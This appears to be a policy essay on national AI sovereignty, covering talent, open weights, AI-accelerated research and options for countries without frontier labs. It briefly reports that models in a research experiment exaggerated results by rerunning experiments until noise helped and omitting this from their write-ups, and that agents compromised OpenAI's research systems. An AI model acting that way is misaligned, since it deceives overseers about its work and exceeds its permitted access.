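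The number of researchers in a country can also mislead, because a few matter far more than the rest. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, says that a handful of researchers can determine whether a company is at the frontier or in the middle of the pack. It adds that a researcher in the top 1% may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so these people can join a rival at will. Many are already rich enough to care more about a company's mission than about another million dollars.

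A country can still use money to bring researchers back, but they will also need chips. Emigrants can bring their skills home, as Moonshot's founder did to China, as long as the country can offer them a serious project. Training replacements takes longer because, beyond the mathematics taught at universities, they must learn to run a very large training job, which they can do only where somebody is running one.

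### Know-how that stays inside companies

Frontier laboratories have no fixed recipe to hand over. According to jhallard, researchers choose many training settings partly by instinct, get excellent results they can't explain, and have to study disappointing runs to find out what went wrong. Early choices also shape later ones, because a company that commits to one kind of model builds its data centres and expertise around it. A laboratory with many users also learns from their requests and corrections, which a newcomer can't do.

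Companies guard this knowledge closely. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

But the condition holds only in part, because people take the knowledge with them when they change jobs. jhallard cites Meta as proof that money can't buy a good team, because Meta had hired star researchers and still trailed the leading laboratories. Meta recovered within months of this argument, so its example now supports the opposite view, as does xAI's.

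AI know-how also goes out of date quickly. A team that left the field in early 2024 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, but every other developer had to learn to build those from scratch too. A country that returns after a few years has less to catch up on if much of what it missed is already obsolete. It would have more to catch up on if methods stopped changing and companies competed on small refinements, as chipmakers do.

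A government can destroy this knowledge by trying to seize it. jhallard imagines the US government forcing Anthropic to remove safeguards from its models. A few senior researchers resign, the rest work more slowly, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is a thought experiment, and staff might react differently in a war, but it illustrates why a government can confiscate a model's weights far more easily than the ability to train the next model.

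### An end to open weights and papers

This condition doesn't hold now, since most leading Chinese developers still publish their weights. But no treaty or law obliges them to continue, and companies change their policies, as Meta did with Muse Spark. In April, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was also moving towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's success as a motive.

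An end to open releases would hurt countries without frontier developers most. They could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier each year. China would lose less, because its own companies produce most of the best open models. American developers would lose a source of ideas, though they have more compute to develop their own.

A country can't compel a foreign company to publish, but it can pay to learn in other ways, such as hiring that company's former staff. Followers could also keep distilling the leaders' models for as long as they had access to them. Closing one channel would therefore lower d in the model, but not to zero. For d to reach zero, leaders would have to keep their methods and models secret, retain all their staff and stop selling access to outsiders at the same time, which would cost them most of their revenue.

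### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI models now do a large share of the work of building their successors. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reported in May that most people he met at frontier laboratories wrote their code entirely through AI systems. On 18 November OpenAI published figures on its own researchers, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's agents finished these shares of the research tasks that staff gave them:

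| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 staff what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%.

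These figures probably overstate the improvement in the models. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Success also varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of difficult coding tasks for the software that serves models. OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), said that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

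Finishing tasks faster doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, so METR tried to measure progress itself. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Across all developers' models, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR ran no controlled experiment, and the estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that research with vaguer goals has sped up as much.

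The best test of original research gave a much weaker result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

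Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Their write-ups barely mentioned the repeated runs or omitted them. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still couldn't match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea was as hard for them as coming up with one.

The experiment covered only one invention, and it used models from the summer, so it may already be out of date. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

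### Could the leader run away?

The case for a runaway lead is that the owner of the best model uses it to build a better one before anyone else can. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) estimates how much a newer model speeds up one research task. METR gave participants eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. Four months is about the shortest lag of any Chinese developer in 2026, so even a close follower would have worked at little more than half the leader's speed on this task.

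The advantage could be larger in practice because leaders don't have to sell their best research tools. jhallard mentions reports that xAI's staff programmed with Claude until Anthropic cut them off. Leaders also have more chips, so they can run more copies of a model at once. Epoch AI thought in April that these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. It warned that the capability gap could then grow even if the compute gap didn't.

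However, research speeds up only as much as its slowest parts allow. If agents did half the work ten times as fast and the other half took as long as before, research overall would go only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says compute may limit research more as other obstacles disappear. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, argues that most tests of AI's research ability use narrow tasks with easily checked results, while real research is much broader.

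Easy improvements may also run out. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the gains found by one well-known automated research program came from adjustments such as changing constants and random seeds. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". Mathematics no longer supports this argument well, because OpenAI's models have since produced much harder results. But those results also showed how much checking such work needs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

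Leaders may slow down for safety reasons. In July OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and computing for that model fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, so total use hardly changed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories stop at agreed limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in the proposed measure. If only American developers observed such limits, Chinese developers could catch up during the pause.

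The technology-gap model shows which of these arguments matters most. Suppose AI doubles g, the leader's growth rate:

| What changes | Where the lag settles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 months |
| The leader's growth doubles | 14 months |
| The leader's growth and the follower's own growth both double | 7 months |
| The leader's growth doubles and the follower's learning halves | 27 months |
| The leader's growth doubles and the follower's learning stops | It grows by 8 months every year |

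As long as the follower keeps learning at the same rate, the lag can't settle above 1/d, or 20 months, however fast the leader grows. If the leader grew faster, though, a 20-month lead would matter far more than it does today, because the leader would make more progress each month. The leader could gain a decisive military or economic advantage in that time, even if the follower could eventually reach the leader's present level. A permanent lead requires the leader to speed up and the follower to lose its means of learning.

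Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for more experiments. The evidence so far supports a real acceleration but not a runaway lead. With a runaway lead, the lag would grow every year even if followers' compute kept pace, and China's lag has shown no such trend so far.

### How this differs from chip fabrication

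Chip fabrication shows what a nearly permanent loss looks like. Most of the same conditions apply, but they are more severe:

| Condition | Frontier AI | Leading-edge chip fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Chips from several suppliers, subject to export licences | Lithography machines that only ASML sells |
| Building time | About 2 years for a data centre | 4 to 6 years for a factory to reach full production |
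| Cost | Grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year | $20 to 30 billion for a large factory, plus early losses |
| Staff | A small group can start a laboratory | A factory needs many specialists and nearby suppliers |
| Know-how | Dates quickly and spreads when people change jobs | Builds up in one factory over many generations |
| Diffusion | Papers, open weights and distillation | Licences and hiring, but nothing comparable to open weights |
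| Gains that favour the leader | AI research tools, still limited | Higher yields and lower costs from volume, well established |

*Tech Edge* (Girishankar, 2026) groups AI with advanced chips as technologies that depend on deep capital markets and research networks. It groups the lithography machines that make the chips with jet engines, as technologies that take decades of partnership between companies to develop. China has prioritized jet engines for years but still has no certified commercial one in flight. A country has to master both classes to fully control chip fabrication, but it can pursue frontier AI with purchased chips if the chipmakers' governments allow the sale.

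For a country with access to chips and the money to buy them, losing frontier AI is currently easier to reverse than losing chip fabrication. Meta recovered in about a year and xAI caught up within 28 months of its founding, whereas Intel needed more than four years to close a smaller gap in chipmaking. A country that had lost its whole AI industry would need longer than either AI company did. A country that can't import chips has to rebuild fabrication before it can rebuild frontier AI on its own, so its AI loss is at least as hard to reverse as the loss of fabrication.

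AI could quickly become harder to recover than chip fabrication if research tools gave their owners a growing advantage while leaders withheld their models and Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. A country trying to return would then have little to copy and would have to compete with laboratories that improved faster each year. Chip fabrication would become easier to recover if a second company began selling EUV machines, or if AI could find in months the process improvements that now take engineers years. Such AI would help most in countries that still had access to a capable model.

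## What can a country do without frontier developers of its own?

A country without a frontier developer can protect itself against suddenly losing foreign models, but it can't replace the newest ones. Its cheapest protection is to store open-weight models and run them on chips it controls, because no foreign government can recall those copies. It can also adapt models to local needs, negotiate guaranteed access, build jointly with other countries, or persuade a foreign developer to move some of its work there. The costs in the first two rows come from Woodward and Rogoyski:

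| Option | Cost | Protection | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight models on domestic infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Existing models keep running if a foreign supplier cuts off access | New releases can stop, and the chips come from abroad |
| Adapt models to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Serves languages and specialised work that foreign developers neglect | The model ages with its foreign base |
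| Negotiate guarantees of access | Mostly political concessions | The newest models, while the agreement holds | The other government can change the terms |
| Develop jointly | Billions of dollars, shared | More compute than one country could afford | Partners must agree on sites and control, and still import chips |
| Attract part of a foreign developer | Tax breaks, power and government contracts | Some leverage over the developer | The developer still has to obey its home government |

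### How much national programmes rely on foreign companies

Most national AI programmes use foreign technology. CNAS found that 63% of the more than 170 infrastructure and model projects in its index disclose at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, have an American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in the April 2026 edition to 37% in August's, but these projects may still run on foreign chips. Nvidia alone supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China that uses no American technology.

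The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and countries outside the ten largest spenders rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars each. These figures combine announcements with money already spent, so they are a better measure of ambition than of progress. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while private investors put 77 times as much into American AI in 2025 alone.

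Japan has a large budget, but Woodward and Rogoyski describe its aim as a selective fallback rather than an attempt to match the United States. They say it wants some domestic models and compute, while its companies continue to rely on global supply chains.

### Running open-weight models at home

A government can download a model's weights, store them and install the model on domestic servers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations also keep two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and regularly practise switching to the stored model. If foreign suppliers cut them off, their service would then get worse but wouldn't stop.

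A country can afford the equipment to run one copy of Kimi K3. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for it. At $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster, that equipment would cost $2 million to $3 million. A budget of $100 million would buy enough for about 30 to 50 copies, not counting electricity and staff. That might cover a government's most sensitive work, but not a whole economy.

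Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer is far too small for frontier training. It draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A machine of Isambard's size can still run large models for public bodies and train a modest national model. A group of British companies plans to release such a model in late 2026.

The chips are the first weakness, because almost every country has to import them. Under an embargo, the country could no longer expand its service or replace failed chips, so it would need to buy spares in advance.

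Developers could also stop publishing weights. If the model a country had already downloaded was six months behind the frontier at that point, it would be 18 months behind a year later. The country could train it further on new data, but that would not make it a next-generation model.

Governments may also restrict foreign open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a lobbying fight set off in July 2026 by reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese ones. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked officials to distinguish between models that a Chinese company operates and published weights that an American company runs. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the opposite position in Washington the same week. Zhou reported in October that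 Washington was not banning the models.

An American ban would not delete weights stored in Brazil or Kenya, but it could still affect users there because most organisations access very large open models through specialised cloud companies, many of them American. A country that wants a dependable fallback therefore needs its own servers as well as the weights.

Falling back on open-weight models would keep translation, coding help and document analysis going at nearly the usual standard. It would do less for cyber defence, where the best open-weight models still lag on the hardest tasks and attackers can download the same models and remove their safeguards.

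### Adapting models to national needs

Most governments that want a national model start with an open-weight model that someone else built and train it further on local text. This process, called fine-tuning, costs far less than training from scratch. Of the 25 projects in CNAS's index that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. According to CNAS, projects in six countries now use Chinese base models, which were largely absent before 2025.

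Llama's popularity is a risk for these countries because Meta did not release the weights of its newer model, Muse Spark. Projects built on Llama may have to switch to a Chinese or French base model, or accept that their current one will become outdated. A government that switches has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing, though it can reuse the local data it collected.

Some countries avoid this problem by training from scratch. CNAS counted 21 such projects by June 2026. About two-thirds of the models had fewer than 70 billion parameters, which is a fortieth of Kimi K3's size. Small models can still be useful. Switzerland trained one called Apertus, and the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. The fine-tuned model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

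India has gone furthest in building for local use. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes Sarvam, a government-supported model meant to cover all 22 of India's national languages. It helps rural patients get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp. American developers have less reason to build for people who speak smaller languages and can pay little, so India benefits from Sarvam even if the model is well behind the frontier.

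The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.14 billion, had 38,000 AI chips in early 2026, all from American companies. Singh and Sengupta add that India has no coordinated way to manage a model after its release, including updating it and correcting its biases. They warn that India risks building "sovereign inputs" without securing "sovereign outcomes".

### Negotiating access

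A guarantee of access is the only option that can provide the newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to seek published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. The United States already negotiates over packages that include more than models. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes a federal programme, open to applications since April, that supports groups of American companies selling chips, cloud services and models together.

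These packages give the buyer control over how it uses AI, but not over the supply. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control even in a partner's own facilities.

American terms have also changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips, with eighteen close allies at the top. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. The United Arab Emirates faced American export restrictions in 2023 because of its ties to Chinese technology companies. It then reduced those ties, and in 2026 Washington gave it a more favourable export status. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the new status lets G42, Abu Dhabi's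 main AI company, buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027.

Joshi concludes that the Emirates exchanged some dependence on China for more dependence on the United States, though they gained bargaining power by investing in American companies. A guarantee is more reliable if breaking it would harm the party that made it. The Netherlands and Taiwan have such leverage through chipmaking, but most countries don't.

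### Sharing the cost with other countries

The European Union has the largest plan for shared compute. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion for AI and to help fund four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht expects none of them to operate before 2028. Woodward and Rogoyski say xAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 chips, more than five gigafactories would have together. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

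Joint funding can reduce financial dependence without reducing dependence on foreign chips. Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, to build a data centre near Paris that will contain 13,800 Nvidia chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At least 17 EU countries plan to start joint AI and computing programmes by early 2027 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

These countries also have to agree on where to build. Spreading the gigafactories across Europe would share out the jobs and make the plan easier to approve, but each site would have less than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2 has today. A coalition that wanted to train a frontier model would do better to put most of its chips in one country and give the others enforceable rights to use them.

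India and the Emirates have tried a simpler arrangement. In February 2026, G42, an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to build a supercomputer in India capable of eight quintillion calculations a second. Emirati investors will pay for it, American companies will supply the chips, and Indian law will govern its data. Joshi calls this "managed interdependence" and considers it more realistic than full independence.

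The deal gives India compute that it might not have bought alone, but it also makes India depend on a second foreign party. Joshi cites reports that G42 plans to build, own and operate such sites for several governments, with India as the first customer. India could then decide what happens to the data, but it would need G42's cooperation and American parts to keep the machine up to date.

### The Gulf's data centres

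The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy to host AI on a much larger scale. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. G42 leads the project with American partners. At $38 billion per gigawatt, which Epoch AI gives as a typical price, the whole campus would cost about $190 billion.

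Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video naming the new campus as a target. Reuters reported in September that officials were revising the project in response (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). They now want to spread it across several sites, some underground, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan or what it would cost. 凤凰网 reported that the first phase would go ahead with extra protection and that its first 200 megawatts were due by the end of the year.

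Hancock reports that G42 is also in early talks to sell a majority stake to American companies, which might help it keep buying chips after 2027. If the sale went ahead, the Emirates would give up control of its leading AI company to secure its chip supply.

Saudi Arabia's counterpart is HUMAIN, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. It has an Arabic model called Allam and partnerships with Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). HUMAIN aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, about four times the capacity of all Saudi data centres in early 2026. Some of this will serve foreign customers. An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts that HUMAIN added to its Nvidia plans in October (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

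Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund wants its companies to rely less on state money, so HUMAIN is looking for other investors and hopes to sell shares by 2029. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes financing that would cover less than 1% of the cost of the 1.9-gigawatt target, at $38 billion per gigawatt. Saudi Arabia also lacks the Emirates' favourable export status.

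Each of the main programmes still depends on something it doesn't control:

| Country or group | What its programme provides | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | First gigawatt under construction, Falcon models | American chips and export rules |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.9-gigawatt target for 2030, Allam | American chips and licences, outside investors |
| European Union | Plans for four or five sites with 100,000 chips each | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
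| India | 38,000 chips, Sarvam | American chips and clouds, Emirati money for its new supercomputer |
| Japan | Some domestic models and compute | Foreign chips and suppliers |

### Could a frontier developer move?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the American president would not need Congress to stop a developer from leaving. Moving AI chips abroad counts as an export, so the government could forbid it. Under an emergency-powers law, the president could also freeze the company's money and block the transfer of its model weights. The company could not smuggle out millions of chips. If it left them behind, it would have to start again without American banks, investors or chip suppliers. Redwood Research expects the US government to block a move even to an ally.

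Leicht agrees that no country can attract a whole frontier developer. Leicht's essay appeared after the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, when some Europeans hoped the company might relocate. Anthropic was then expecting about a million Amazon chips from one project, while the EU's entire public computing network had roughly 57,000 chips. Leicht also warns that a public invitation could hurt Anthropic, because American officials might treat the company as disloyal.

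Leicht instead wants allied democracies to attract a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business. A country that hosted part of a developer's operations could threaten to shut the data centres there if the company broke a promise of access. It could also tax some of the income that AI generates, which would matter if AI replaced workers who now pay income tax. In return, it would have to offer long government contracts, investment from pension funds, quick permits, ample energy and copyright rules at least as permissive as America's. Energy may be the strongest of these attractions, since Chatham House thinks it could become the main limit on AI by 2030.

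Redwood Research expects even gradual moves to provoke a backlash, whereas Leicht thinks Washington might accept them as investment in American companies. The Gulf projects partly support Leicht's view, because the US government has backed a very large campus abroad. But they don't show that Washington would tolerate a host country using such a campus against American policy.

The host's leverage would also have limits. A government that shut down a data centre would cut off some of its own users, and it could not force the developer to install a new model there against American orders. The threat of a shutdown would work better in a commercial dispute with the developer than in a dispute with the American government.

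### Should a country build its own models anyway?

The case against building frontier models is that most users don't need them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that most countries neither can nor need to match the frontier. It recommends enough domestic compute for essential services and says the main way countries will fall behind is by failing to use the AI already available to them. Even in cyber defence, older models can sort through security logs, review code and help decide which flaws to fix first.

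Waiting also has some historical support. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through research and open-source software, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. A country that had built its own encryption industry only to escape those controls would have solved a temporary problem.

Supporters of building domestic frontier AI can point to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. China, Russia and even Europe, a US ally, therefore paid for satellite systems of their own (BeiDou, a restored GLONASS and Galileo), which together cost them tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even less credible for AI, because private companies control the models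 and answer to shareholders as well as to their government.

The comparison is weaker on cost. Europe has to maintain Galileo and replace its satellites, but an older satellite still gives a useful position. A frontier model falls behind within months, and each new generation costs more. Staying a year behind would be much cheaper. Better algorithms and chips cut the cost of a given level of capability to about a quarter each year, and last year's best training run cost between two-sevenths and half as much as this year's. These figures imply that reproducing last year's best model costs between a fourteenth and an eighth as much as the leader's current training run.

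If that run costs $500 million, the follower pays $35 million to $60 million, plus the cost of experiments, which is usually larger. If the leaders' costs kept growing at the same rates, a follower that stayed a year behind would be paying between about $500 million and $1.5 billion per run after three more years. The EU could afford this for some time, but few countries could alone.

For now, a country can download an open-weight model that is less than a year behind the frontier and pay nothing to train it. A domestic model would therefore serve mainly as insurance against an end to open releases. The country would have to start paying for it before releases ended, because researchers who had never trained a large model could not produce one quickly. A small training programme could keep a team in practice and improve the country's ability to test and adapt foreign models.
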